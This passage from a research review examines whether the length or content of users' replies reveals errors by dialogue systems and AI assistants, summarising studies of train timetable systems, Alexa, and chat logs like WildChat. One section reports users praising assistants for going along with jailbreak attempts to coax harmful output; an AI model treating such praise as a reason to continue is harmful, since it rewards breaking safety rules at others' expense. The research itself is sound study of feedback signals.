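But the length of a correction depends on how much information the assistant is missing, which may have little to do with how serious the error was. If an assistant searches for flights to France when the user wants to go to Texas, "No, Paris, Texas" corrects a large error in three words. A small misunderstanding about the tone of a wedding speech could take a paragraph to correct. Research on spoken dialogue systems tests the link between trouble and length more directly, by counting people's words after real machine errors.

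### Hedged acceptances and blunt refusals

Kendrick and Torreira tested whether acceptances are generally plain and refusals padded, as in Bea's two replies. They used 195 responses to requests, offers, invitations, proposals and suggestions in recorded telephone calls. People accepted in 123 cases and didn't in the other 72.

The researchers then looked separately at the turn format. They counted an acceptance as qualified if, for example, the speaker said "maybe", made it depend on someone else's approval, or sounded reluctant. They counted a refusal as flat if it contained an explicit "no" or similar and nothing to soften it. They treated the remaining refusals as having the padded format that conversation analysts expect:

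| | Plain format | Padded format |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 87 | 36 |
| Refusal | 18 | 54 |

29% of acceptances were padded and 25% of refusals were plain. Format does carry some information, since refusals made up 60% of padded responses but only 17% of plain ones. Someone who guessed that every padded response was a refusal and every plain one an acceptance would be right 72% of the time, but someone who always guessed "acceptance" would already be right 63% of the time.

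A word count would probably do worse than this, because the researchers used evidence that it leaves out. Their criteria for a qualified acceptance included a low or quiet tone of voice, and whether the other person went on to treat the acceptance as inadequate. Three of their examples show how badly length can match the action:

- **A hedged yes.** Skip asks Joyce whether Sunday would be all right, and Joyce says "Yes as far as I know." This takes six words because Joyce still has to check with her husband.
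- **A short refusal.** Emma invites Nancy to visit, and Nancy says "You're a real sweetheart." Kendrick and Torreira count this as a refusal because Nancy gives thanks at the point where an acceptance could have come. It has four words, the same number as Bea's acceptance.
- **A longer, friendly refusal.** Leslie offers Joy some frozen fruit to repay a favour, and Joy says "Oh Les for goodness sake no I don't want anything." This flat refusal has ten words. Accepting the fruit might have suggested that Joy did the favour to get something back, so refusing firmly was the generous thing to do.

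The first word of a response can be more informative than its length. Of the 27 responses that began with "well", 21 were refusals. But most refusals didn't begin with "well", so a system that looked only for that word would miss them.

Some speakers don't soften disagreement at all. Goodwin (1983), in *Aggravated Correction and Disagreement in Children's Conversations*, examined over 175 sequences of correction and disagreement among urban Black children, looking at "aggravated", or unsoftened, forms. Goodwin illustrates the distinction with two requests for a tool, "You using the wire cutters now?" and the blunter, shorter "Gimme the wire cutters!" The link between disagreement and extra words should be weaker in groups where people disagree bluntly.

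Delay is no more reliable a sign of trouble than padding. Kendrick and Torreira found that the most common gap before the first word was about a quarter of a second for both acceptances and refusals. Refusals became more common than acceptances only after gaps of roughly 700 milliseconds or more. Timing was more closely related to a response's format than to whether it accepted or refused. Flat refusals often started before the other person had finished speaking, while qualified acceptances typically started after about half a second.

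*When delayed responses are productive* (2020) reports that when someone had been resisting what the other person wanted, a long delay could even mean they were about to cooperate. The pause separates the new response from the earlier refusal, which helps the person change course without losing face. The paper draws on recordings of mediators with potential clients, salespeople with customers, and police negotiators and emergency call-takers with people in suicidal crisis.

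### Interest can be long or short

The evidence so far concerns refusals, answers and repairs, but people also talk at length because they have a story to tell. Thompson and colleagues distinguish questions that ask for a specific piece of information from questions that call for a telling, which can take several sentences. "How was your trip?" is of the second kind, so a long answer is expected, and a friend who hears only "fine" might wonder what went wrong.

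People also answer one story with another. In a Danish recording, a teenager described how her boyfriend's finger stuck out from his hand in a way she found unappealing. Her friend then brought up an ex-boyfriend who had lost part of a finger. This showed that the friend had understood the point of the first story and had something to add. She had no problem to repair and nothing to refuse. The user who wrote 40 words about a grandmother's bread pudding was doing much the same.

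The same conversation shows that a very interested reply can be short. Once the first girl realised she knew the ex-boyfriend, she asked a string of questions, including "which one?" while looking at her own fingers. When her friend pointed to the left index finger, she clutched her hands and let out a shocked "no?" In typed text, that "no?" would look much like a rejection, and a word count would group both replies with "what?"

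Agreement can be long too. A guest who loves the bread pudding might just say "yes, lovely", or might ask for the recipe, praise the custard and recall the last time someone made it. Pomerantz found that agreement doesn't need extra words, but this doesn't mean that people who use extra words are disagreeing.

### From spoken conversation to typed chat

Most of these findings come from people speaking to each other, while most users of today's assistants type to a machine. Either difference, in the medium or in the conversation partner, could affect the length of replies.

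Typing by itself seems to leave the basic practices in place. Meredith and Stokoe (2014), in *Repair*, compared spoken conversation with one-to-one Facebook chat and concluded that online interaction is an adaptation of spoken exchange. They found that repair happened in the chats as it does in speech, and that some of it was visible in the messages. Typists can also reword a message before sending it, so a reader may never know that the writer replaced a blunt "no" with something kinder.

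Some signs of trouble disappear in writing. A chat log doesn't record breaths or tone of voice, and a pause before a message may only mean that the user was typing or doing something else. But a polite refusal could be just as long in writing, since the 30 words in Bea's refusal already exclude the hesitations, and she could have sent them as a text message.

Typing may also change which kind of repair people use. Dingemanse and colleagues estimated that the chance of someone using an open request such as "huh?" was 39% in ordinary conditions, 78% when noise interfered with the original turn, and 76% when people talked over each other. Neither noise nor overlapping talk can obscure an assistant's written answer, and a user who missed something can reread it. Typed repairs might therefore be more specific than spoken ones, and so somewhat longer, but these studies didn't test this.

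The change from a human partner to a machine probably matters more, because users may feel they have no relationship to protect. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) compared messages customers sent to human agents with messages sent to chatbots built on large language models. They had another language model score each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities.

Messages to humans scored 14.5% higher on politeness and formality than messages to chatbots, and 5.3% higher on grammar. Informativeness, clarity and emotional intensity didn't differ significantly.

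Zhang and Yu illustrate how much style can affect length with a 21-word request for help with flights and hotels in Paris. A language model cut it to five words, "paris next month. flights hotels?", which makes much the same request without the greeting and most of the grammar. The researchers instructed the model to make the message terse, so the example doesn't show how much real users shorten their messages.

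The study provides limited evidence about replies. Zhang and Yu describe messages to chatbots as terser, but length isn't one of their six scores. They also looked at the stage when customers explain what they want, before the chatbot has had much chance to give a wrong answer. People who make brief requests might still write at length when the answer disappoints them.

Zhang and Yu also describe earlier research that measured the number of words directly. It studied a customer chat service that combined humans and software, and either revealed or hid the humans' involvement. Users who knew that humans were involved wrote more words per message and used more complex sentences, mainly because they cared about the impression they made. This supports the idea that people use some words with each other for social reasons and drop them when they think they are talking to a machine.

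*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) sorted conversations with an assistant into three levels of user politeness, and about 95% of those with human users fell into one level. The researchers suggest that people may see the assistant as a tool and care more about clarity and efficiency than courtesy. Language models playing users were overly polite by comparison, so a developer who studied disagreement using simulated users might find a lot of padding that real users would leave out.

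If people do stop softening their disagreements with machines, one of the two main reasons to expect long replies after a bad answer becomes much weaker. The other reason, that the person has something to explain, still applies. Bea explained herself so that Rose wouldn't feel rejected, whereas the user who can't have dairy and has a broken oven explains so that the assistant can produce a better recipe. That complaint is still 40 words long, although nothing in it except one "please" is there to spare the assistant's feelings.

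The need to supply missing information may also partly explain why complaints in the benchmark from Hong and colleagues were so long. If so, long replies should mostly follow errors that the user has the knowledge and patience to correct. A user who can't tell what went wrong, or doesn't think the assistant can fix it, has no reason to write more than "no".

There is little direct evidence on how people disagree with assistants. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) notes that researchers have paid comparatively little attention to users' politeness towards AI, and that some studies examine isolated prompts instead of extended conversations. It also cites a finding that users adapt their conversational style to the assistant's, so complaints might be longer when the assistant is wordy. A better test would have the same people turn down the same bad suggestion,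 sometimes from a person and sometimes from an assistant, and count the words that soften the refusal separately from the words that explain it.

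## Reply length after errors in spoken dialogue systems

People say more after a spoken dialogue system makes an error, at least when they are looking up trains by telephone. These systems are programs that help someone complete a task by talking with them, and early ones often misheard their users. Researchers who had set the task could tell which of the system's turns contained an error and count the words in the caller's next reply.

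In *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction*, Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues (2001) analysed 120 conversations. Twenty people each made six enquiries, three with each of two Dutch timetable systems. One system mainly used implicit checks, which put the information it had recognised into the next question, as in "When do you want to travel to Amsterdam?" The other used only explicit checks, which just asked the user to confirm that information, as in "So you want to travel to Amsterdam?"

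The researchers counted a check as a problem if any of its information was wrong. Either the system had misheard the caller, or it had made a false assumption, such as that the caller wanted to travel that day. Of 443 pairs of check and reply, 145 involved a problem:

| Type of check | Correct checks | Average reply | Checks with a problem | Average reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 211 | 1.68 words | 116 | 3.44 words |
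| Implicit | 87 | 3.21 words | 29 | 7.12 words |

With both kinds of check, replies were about twice as long after a problem. This evidence from people talking to a machine supports the view that long replies show trouble.

But the wording of the check affected reply length about as much as the error did. Replies were typically about three words long after both correct implicit checks and faulty explicit ones, so no single word-count cutoff could separate good turns from bad ones across both systems.

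### Why implicit checks cost the caller more

A caller can answer "no" when the system explicitly asks them to confirm wrong information. Many callers also gave the right information straight away, so their replies averaged more than one word.

An implicit check gives the caller no obvious way to say "no". In one conversation, a caller wanted to go from Eindhoven to Reuver, and the system asked, "On what day do you want to travel from Eindhoven to Winsum?" Answering "Saturday" would have accepted Winsum, and "no" doesn't answer a question about days. The caller had to reject the destination assumed in the question, and said, "I want to travel at 8 o'clock from Eindhoven to Reuver." This reply repeats the departure station, which the system already had right, and still doesn't give a day.

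The counts fit this explanation. "No" or an equivalent appeared in 57% of replies to faulty explicit checks but 15% of replies to faulty implicit ones. After faulty implicit checks, 92% of replies corrected something and 61% repeated information. Only 37% added new information, compared with 54% when the check was correct. Many callers therefore put off answering the system's question to deal with the error.

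A few callers said nothing after an error. One asked to travel on the first day of Christmas, and when the system asked what time they wanted to travel on July 12, the caller stayed silent. Callers were silent after 10% of faulty implicit checks, and these silences would be the shortest possible replies in a word count.

The length of a correction therefore depends partly on how the machine presents its mistake. The user who can't have dairy wrote 40 words because the assistant had already written a full recipe based on its assumptions. If it had first asked "Do you eat dairy?", the user could have answered in one word.

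### How well length picks out errors

Krahmer and colleagues calculated precision and recall for each feature of a reply, because a difference in averages isn't enough to work out how often long replies follow errors. Precision is the share of replies with the feature that followed a problem. Recall is the share of all problems that were followed by a reply with the feature.

| Feature of the reply | Precision, explicit | Recall, explicit | Precision, implicit | Recall, implicit |
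|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 8 words | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Corrects information | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Contains no confirmation, such as "yes" | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

Replies of more than eight words usually followed a problem, but most problems didn't get such a reply. After explicit checks, flagging only these long replies missed nine problems in ten, while flagging replies without a "yes" caught nearly all problems. The second method was useless after implicit checks, because nobody answers "When do you want to travel?" with "yes", whether or not the system's assumptions in the question are right.

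Corrections were the best sign of an error overall. Their perfect precision is unsurprising, since a caller can hardly correct information that is already right. The researchers labelled the replies by hand, so the result does not show how well a system could recognise corrections automatically, which is the harder task.

The eight-word limit also understates how well length can detect problems after implicit checks. Judging from the study's separate figures for replies of fewer than six words, a six-word limit would have caught roughly four in five of these problems, though about a third of the replies it flagged would have been false alarms. After explicit checks, the lower limit would still have caught only about one problem in five.

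The researchers then tested how well a program could detect problems using several features at once. It classified each reply by finding the most similar ones among all the others:

| Information used | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "no problem") | 68.2% |
| Whether the reply confirms | 83.0% |
| How much the reply corrects | 90.4% |
| Both of these | 96.1% |
| All features, including reply length | 96.9% |

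This test used 487 replies, so the increase from 96.1% to 96.9% amounts to four more correct classifications. Length and all the other features together added almost nothing once the program had information about confirmations and corrections.

These percentages depend on hand labelling, and the researchers describe them as the best a real system could achieve. They cite a follow-up that reached 90% using only information available to a real system, namely its recent questions and the output of its speech recogniser.

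The 487 replies included 44 that the researchers had left out of the earlier counts. In some of these, the caller had accepted wrong information, by accident or on purpose. The classification test treated an explicitly accepted error as no error. No feature of the next reply is likely to reveal a mistake that the caller has missed, so all of these figures overestimate how many errors a system could find.

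### What a long reply means when errors are rare

The precision of 0.73 applies to a system in which more than a third of the explicit checks contained a problem. If a system got only 5% of its checks wrong, an equally long reply would be much weaker evidence of a problem.

We can work out how much weaker from the figures for explicit checks:

1. Recall was 0.10, so about 12 of the 116 problems got a reply of more than eight words.
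2. Precision was 0.73, so those 12 were 73% of all the long replies. There were therefore about 16 long replies, and 4 of them followed a correct check.
3. There were 211 correct checks, so about 2% of them got a long reply.
4. Long replies were therefore about five times as common after a problem (10%) as after a correct check (2%). This number, 10 / 2 = 5, is called the likelihood ratio.
5. Now take 1,000 checks by the better system, of which 50 are wrong and 950 are right. The wrong ones get 10% of 50 = 5 long replies, and the right ones get 2% of 950 = 19.
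6. Of the 24 long replies, 5 follow an error. 5 / 24 = 21%, or about one in five.

The rule would also miss 45 of the 50 errors. The calculation assumes that callers would react to rare errors as they did to frequent ones. They might react more strongly to rare errors out of surprise, or they might not notice them.

When errors are rare, other features also produce many false alarms. Flagging every reply without a "yes" would catch 47 of the 50 errors, but it would also flag 67 correct checks, because about 7% of correct checks got no "yes". Only 41% of the flagged replies would follow an error. Long replies to implicit checks are a better sign of trouble. Their likelihood ratio is about 18, so at a 5% error rate roughly half of them would follow an error. But that ratio depends on a single false alarm among 87 correct checks, so the true value could be very different.

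Error rates in real use can be much higher than 5%. Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024) recorded four weeks of Alexa use in 15 older adults' homes and found errors in 24.76% of 2,552 exchanges (*Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*). With a likelihood ratio of five and an error rate of 25%, a long reply would mean trouble about 63% of the time.

The error rate also changes within a conversation. *Characterizing and Recognizing Spoken Corrections in Human-Computer Dialogue* (Levow, 1998) analyzed a trial of SpeechActs, a Sun Microsystems system that let people use their email and calendar by telephone. The system failed to recognise 16% of utterances that followed a success, but 44% of those that followed a failure. If long replies were as informative there as in the Dutch data, a long reply would mean trouble about half the time after a success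 and 80% of the time after a failure. A developer would therefore need to know how the conversation had been going to interpret a long reply.

### Longer in seconds, with the same words

Levow suspected that people made a second recognition error more likely by changing how they spoke after the first. Levow compared 302 pairs of utterances, each made up of one the system failed to recognise and the speaker's repeat of it in the same words. The repeats lasted significantly longer and contained longer pauses. In one pair, the repeat lasted 18% longer and its pauses were five times as long.

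People do the same with newer devices. In *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech*, Cohn, Barreda and colleagues (2024) had 68 adults and 49 children read sentences such as "The word is pig" to an Amazon Echo and to a human experimenter. Both followed a script that included staged mishearings. Participants took longer to repeat a sentence after being misheard than after being heard correctly. They also took longer when speaking to the Echo than to the person, even when the Echo had made no mistake. The wording was fixed, so neither difference would show up in a word count.

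A study of freer conversations needs more careful interpretation. *Characterizing and Predicting Corrections in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Litman, Hirschberg and Swerts, 2006) examined 2,328 turns that 39 students spoke to TOOT, an American train information system, and labelled 672 of them as corrections. On average, a speaker's corrections lasted 1.16 seconds longer than their other turns, a large difference given that turns averaged 1.92 seconds.

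They also sorted the corrections by how their content compared with the turn the system had failed to understand. Their examples all correct "I want to go to Boston on Sunday", which has eight words:

| What the user did | Share of corrections | Example | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated it | 39% | "I want to go to Boston on Sunday" | 8 |
| Left something out | 32% | "I want to go to Boston" | 6 |
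| Rephrased it | 19% | "To Boston on Sunday" | 4 |
| Added something | 8% | "To Boston on Sunday at 8 p.m." | 7 |
| Added and left out | 2% | "I want to arrive Sunday at 8 p.m." | 8 |

Most people who corrected TOOT repeated themselves or said less. Even the example correction that adds a time is one word shorter than the original turn. So a correction can take longer to say without containing more words than the turn it repeats.

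Corrections probably still had more words than the average turn, since they lasted longer, contained slightly less silence, and weren't spoken at a significantly different rate. The 1.16-second difference comes from comparing corrections with everything else the person said, which would include answers such as "yes", while the categories compare each correction with one earlier turn. The extra words would mostly reflect what people were correcting, because a request for a train to Boston is longer than a "yes" whether or not the system understands it the first time.

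TOOT's response to a failure also affected the user's reply. When it recognised nothing, it asked the user to repeat the utterance, and 59% of the corrections that followed were simple repetitions. When it misrecognised something and carried on, only 32% of the corrections were repetitions, and 40% left out part of the original utterance.

Users had a practical reason not to elaborate, since recognition errors occurred in 90% of corrections that added content but 45% of repetitions. When a problem persisted, later corrections tended to have more words, much as repairs between people become more specific, but the correlation was only 0.11.

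One version of TOOT led the conversation and used explicit checks, while another shared the lead with the user and checked implicitly. The first took more turns per task (13.4 against 11.7) but needed far fewer corrections (1.3 against 4.6), and the students rated their satisfaction with it at 31 out of 40, compared with 24 for the second. They seem to have minded correcting the system more than having a longer conversation, though who led may also have affected the scores.

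### "No" as good news

A second study of the Dutch timetable calls, *The Dual of Denial* by Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, examined 109 negative answers. Some rejected wrong information, while others answered questions such as whether the caller wanted to hear the connection again, where "no" did not indicate a problem.

The answers that rejected wrong information averaged 5.42 words besides any "no", compared with 2.61 for the harmless answers. The extra words in the harmless answers were mostly politeness, while those in the rejections usually supplied the right information. The difference in length fits the pattern of longer replies after errors, but individual answers varied widely. The study's examples include "nee dankuwel" ("no thank you") and "nee vanavond" ("no, tonight"), which are both two words long in Dutch, though only the second corrects anything.

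Listeners could often tell the two kinds of "no" apart without hearing those extra words. The researchers cut out 40 instances of "no" and played them to 25 people, who judged whether the speaker was signalling a problem. A clear majority judged correctly for 17 of the 20 that signalled no problem and 15 of the 20 that rejected an error. The "no" after an error lasted 343 milliseconds on average, compared with 226 otherwise, and usually ended on a rising pitch.

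### From timetables to current assistants

The timetable studies cover a narrow kind of trouble. The systems asked for a station, a day or a time, which the caller knew and could give in a few words. Krahmer and colleagues point out that the features they studied correspond to corrections, and that other problems, such as an ambiguous question, might produce different replies.

When the task was looser, many of the longer turns contained approval, because a satisfied user went on to the next question. Bell and Gustafson (2000), in *Positive and Negative User Feedback in a Spoken Dialogue Corpus*, studied 33 people who searched for apartments in Stockholm with the help of an animated character partly controlled by a human operator. They found feedback on the previous turn in 18% of 1,845 utterances, and about two thirds of it was positive. The feedback typically came at the start of a longer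 turn, as when a user remarked that a building was "very old indeed" and then asked when another was built.

The equipment also affected length. With an earlier system that required people to press a button to talk, 89% of the feedback came in a turn of its own, compared with 6% in the apartment search, where the microphone stayed open. The share of utterances that contained feedback also ranged from none to 70% across people.

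Mahmood and colleagues observed people choosing their own requests at home, where repeating the request was also the most common way to deal with an error. One participant tried to silence a reminder by saying "Alexa, I took my medicine." She then tried "Yes, I took my medicine", "Cancel medicine", and finally "Cancel the alert", which worked. Her replies shortened from five words to two or three.

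Another participant asked about Joe Biden's parents and got an answer about a family of viruses. He told Alexa it had done "a really good job at answering a question I did not ask you." His full reply was 17 words long, and a developer who rewarded the system for either long user replies or praise would mistakenly count it as a success.

Apart from trying to fix the problem, participants reacted aloud to only 13.77% of errors. The most common reaction was "no", but some people laughed, thanked Alexa or said something nice. When the researchers also counted attempts to fix the problem, they could tell that participants had noticed about 80% of the errors. Whether someone asked for the same thing again would therefore be a much better sign of an error than how much they said.

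Work from 2026 suggests that errors and short corrections are still common with voice interfaces. In *VoiceAlign* (2026), people editing text by voice recovered from errors with commands such as "undo that". Some also vented their frustration aloud, and the software typed it into the document. A word count would give more weight to these outbursts than to the commands that fixed the errors. Typed corrections can be just as brief. One user in *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) answered an unsatisfactory draft with the single word "SHORTER".

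Current voice agents still use explicit checks, now often called read-backs. The benchmark *τ-Elicitation* (2026) tests how well such agents collect details from callers. The agents' first entries were wrong for 69% of items with a GPT model, 65% with Gemini and 42% with Grok. The GPT and Gemini agents checked about two thirds of their wrong entries and half of their correct ones, while Grok checked nearly everything. Even after checking, agents often kept the error or invented a replacement.

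At those error rates, a long reply to a read-back would usually mean trouble, if callers responded as the Dutch ones did in 2001. But misheard details are only part of what goes wrong now. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026), a long-term study of one user with Down syndrome, found that Alexa's failure to follow the thread of a conversation became a prominent problem once the user began to treat it as a conversational partner. A user can't fix that by naming the right station, and may need to explain the whole conversation again or give up.

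## The case for reading what a reply does and ignoring its length

In the Dutch train calls, reply length was almost useless for detecting errors once it was clear whether the caller had confirmed or corrected something. Some researchers think the same is true of replies to AI assistants. In their view, a reply is evidence about the previous turn because of what the user does in it, such as thanking or correcting the assistant, and users can do either in two words or fifty.

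This would explain why the evidence links longer replies to both satisfaction and trouble. The average length of replies in a log depends on the mix of actions in it. Length will go with trouble if most of the long replies are corrections, as in the train calls, but may go with satisfaction if most are stories about people's pets. A developer who looks at the actions doesn't need to know the mix in advance, but does need a reliable way to recognise each action and some idea of what it shows about the preceding answer.

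### Five types of feedback

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted users' comments on an assistant's answers into four negative types and one positive type. One of the three researchers then read 223 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chats with 25 language models, and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of the conversations.

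The table gives their counts, with invented replies from a user who has asked for a packing list for a week in Iceland in March:

| Type of feedback | Cases | Short example | Long example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | 37 | "A packing list for Iceland." | "Let me try again. We're going to Iceland for a week in March, and I want a list of everything that should go in our suitcases." |
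| Asks for clarification | 24 | "Are you sure?" | "You've put a swimsuit on the list, which seems odd for March. Is it for the hotel, or do people there really swim outdoors in winter?" |
| Points out an error and corrects it | 18 | "No, March." | "This is a list for July. We're going in March, when it freezes most nights, so swap the sandals and shorts for thermals and proper boots." |
| Points out an error without correcting it | 13 | "That's wrong." | "I've read this twice and it can't be right. Nobody who has ever been to Iceland would pack like this, and I expected a lot better." |
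| Praises the answer | 9 | "Perfect, thanks!" | "This is brilliant. I'd never have thought of a sleep mask, and my husband, who always overpacks, has promised to take only what's on the list." |

The five long replies here have 26 words each, and the five short ones have at most five words. The 20-word rule from the BlenderBot experiment would therefore label the packing list good after every long reply and bad after every short one.

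Feedback in real chats is often fairly long. The passages that Don-Yehiya and colleagues later extracted automatically averaged 52.5 tokens, or roughly 40 words, about as long as the two long replies about bread pudding. But an average doesn't show how widely the lengths vary, and their examples of praise include "ty".

Praise is usually easy to recognise from its vocabulary, but some other types of reply depend on context. "A packing list for Iceland." looks like a new request unless you know the user has just asked for the same thing.

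### Grounding acts

Another way to classify replies comes from research on grounding, the process by which people in a conversation establish that they understand each other. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, divide grounding acts into those that advance the conversation, those that clear up uncertainty, and those that address a misunderstanding. Either side can perform them. These invented examples all come from the user with the trip to Iceland:

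| Group | Act | Short example | Long example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing | Next turn: makes the expected move, such as answering a question about dates | "In March." | "We fly out on the third of March and come home on the tenth." |
| Advancing | Acknowledgement: shows understanding | "OK, got it." | "I see, so layers matter more than one big coat, because we'll be in and out of warm buildings all day." |
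| Advancing | Follow-up: builds on the answer | "And for kids?" | "That covers the two of us. What would you add for a six-year-old who hates hats and a baby in a carrier?" |
| Disambiguating | Clarification: asks what something meant | "Which boots?" | "When you say waterproof boots, do you mean hiking boots, or would the rubber ones I wear for gardening do?" |
| Disambiguating | Overresponse: gives more than the other side asked for, here the month | "March, by car." | "March, and we've hired a car, my mother's coming, she can't walk far, and we'd love to see the northern lights." |
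| Addressing | Repair: corrects a misunderstanding | "I meant the country." | "I meant Iceland the country. You've given me a shopping list for Iceland the supermarket, which I can manage on my own." |
| Addressing | Reformulation: asks the same thing in other words | "What should we pack?" | "What should two adults who are spending a week in Iceland in March put in their suitcases to stay warm and dry?" |
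| Addressing | Restart: leaves and asks again in a new chat | "Iceland packing list" | "Please write a packing list for two adults who are spending a week in Iceland in March." |

Shaikh and colleagues compared users' conversations with two AI systems with conversations in which a person played the assistant. The AI conversations came from Bing Chat and from WildChat, a log of chats that people shared in return for free access to OpenAI's models. Repairs and reformulations together made up about 23% of users' turns with the AI systems and 7% with a person. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough.

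Trouble also tended to continue once it started, as it did with the telephone systems. The chance that a user's turn addressed a misunderstanding rose from 12% to 30% in WildChat, and from 8% to 32% in Bing Chat, if the user's previous turn had also addressed one.

Researchers disagree about whether a request to change an answer, a very common kind of reply, means the answer fell short. Shaikh and colleagues give "Can you make it longer?" as an example of a follow-up, which advances the conversation because the user has understood the story and wants to build on it. But Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, treat a request to make a poem rhyme more as a sign that the poem was unsatisfactory. Liu and colleagues take the same view of the user who wanted a label on the y-axis.

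The same reply can signal both satisfaction and trouble. Someone who asks for a longer story may like the one they got, but a longer one would have served them better from the start. The request is good evidence of what the assistant should have written, but weak evidence of whether the user is happy.

Some follow-up questions don't show that the previous answer fell short. In one example from Jin and colleagues, a user asks what wearing a hood signifies in an imagined world, and then how the different social classes there see it. The researchers count the second question as feedback on an unsatisfactory answer, but the user may have asked it because the first answer was interesting. So knowing what a reply does isn't always enough to know whether the answer before it was good.

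### How often users react

Liu and colleagues used the five types of feedback to label every user turn after the opening request in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. To check the labels, two of them independently labelled about 54 conversations and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.70 for whether a turn contained feedback, 0.74 for whether the feedback was positive, negative or absent, and 0.60 for the exact type. People can therefore recognise these actions fairly consistently, though they often disagree about the exact type.

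They found that feedback was more common later in conversations:

| User's turn | LMSYS turns with feedback | WildChat turns with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

The true rates are probably lower. The LMSYS conversations came from the earlier set in which Don-Yehiya had found feedback, so they aren't typical. The WildChat figures are also hard to reconcile with the same study's accuracy scores for each label, which imply that only about a quarter of the turns in that test contained feedback.

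Jin and colleagues provide a larger but less careful count. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort the messages in over a million WildChat conversations. Leaving out the opening requests, the messages divided as follows:

- **New request:** 55%
- **New attempt at the same request, with feedback:** 36%
- **New attempt at the same request, without feedback:** 7%
- **Praise:** 2%

They also found that feedback made up 83% of users' messages after the fifth turn. Users who got what they wanted have mostly left by then, and those still writing are more likely to have a problem. The high percentage therefore doesn't show that assistants get worse as a conversation goes on.

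Praise is rare for similar reasons. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that correcting a model can get the user a better answer, while thanking it has less practical use. Jin and colleagues add that people often end the conversation once they are satisfied. A developer who learned only from what users write would therefore see far more failures than successes, even if most answers were good.

The feedback messages in WildChat averaged 272 characters, compared with 725 for opening requests. An opening request has to set out the whole task, so it isn't a useful baseline for the length of replies. We also can't tell from these averages whether complaints are longer than thanks.

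### Recognising actions automatically

A developer with millions of conversations can't label them by hand, and the first attempts to have language models do it went badly. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran Mixtral, an open model, on conversations they had already labelled. It marked 134 passages as feedback, but only 58 of these matched the 101 they had found themselves, for a precision of 43% and a recall of 58%. Those figures don't take into account whether the model chose the right type of feedback.

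Many of the apparent mistakes were debatable. For example, one user asked an assistant how it worked, then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The model labelled the second question as a request for clarification, while the human labeller considered it a new question.

The list of types was essential. When the researchers removed it and asked only for passages that revealed how satisfied the user was, the model returned 693 passages, and none matched the researchers' own. It often picked the original request, which the user had written before there was an answer to judge.

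Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini better instructions and some worked examples, but it still chose correctly between praise, negative feedback and no feedback in only 55% of turns. Its negative feedback labels were right 30% of the time, and its praise labels 26%. Shaikh and colleagues had more success with the same model and their own list of acts, scoring 0.75 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall.

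All of these models are now well behind the best available, so a developer today could probably do much better. But a better model can't settle cases where the researchers disagree, such as whether a request for a longer story is a complaint. Shaikh and colleagues found that much of the early disagreement between their human labellers was over whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up. The distinction is crucial to this view because a clarification suggests something was unclear, while a follow-up suggests the user understood.

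### Praise for answers that should have been refusals

Even a thank-you may not mean that an answer was good. Liu and colleagues found that users tended to praise the assistant for going along with requests it should have refused.

They noticed this after scoring 6,000 user messages for toxicity. In both LMSYS and WildChat, the messages that led to answers users praised were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When they read the LMSYS examples, they found many attempts to "jailbreak" the model, or get it to break its safety rules. These users praised the model to encourage it to carry out harmful tasks, so a reply like "Great, keep going" was a way to get the next answer as well as a reaction to the last one.

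The researchers don't say what share of praise was of this kind, and the difference in toxicity was small. They also used automatic labels to find the praise, so some messages in that group probably never received any. The problem also seems to depend on the users. The researchers scored messages for quality on features such as how specific and complex the request was. In LMSYS, where people often come to test models, messages that led to praise averaged 0.18, compared with 0.31 for random ones. In WildChat, which is closer to everyday use, messages that led to praise scored slightly higher than random ones, at 0.33 compared with 0.31.

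When a user thanks an assistant for harmful instructions, the thanks are accurate evidence of satisfaction, but developers want more from an assistant than satisfied users. Judging replies by their content instead of their length doesn't solve this problem, since even a perfect measure of satisfaction would reward the harmful answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* includes a similar warning that users' follow-ups may encourage evasive, misleading or rule-breaking answers. Jin and colleagues tried to guard against this by telling their model to follow safety guidelines when it revised an answer, even if the user suggested otherwise.

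### Does training on replies work?

If the content of a user's reply is good evidence about an answer, training on that evidence should improve the assistant. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained the open model Mistral 7B on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original's in 78% of comparisons. But when they instead trained the model on the same number of randomly chosen chats, GPT-4 preferred its answers to the original's in 75%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on examples of chat, which the original model hadn't been trained for, and choosing praised answers added little.

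Liu and colleagues got mixed results from using complaints to train models. They had GPT-4o-mini replace answers that users had criticised, working either from the request alone or with the user's feedback as a guide. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the new answers. For comparison, they also trained the same models on new answers to randomly chosen requests.

They tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, and on a sample of 500 questions from WildBench, which are longer and harder. These are the results for training on WildChat, where higher scores are better:

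| New answers used for training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| To requests with criticised answers, ignoring the feedback | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
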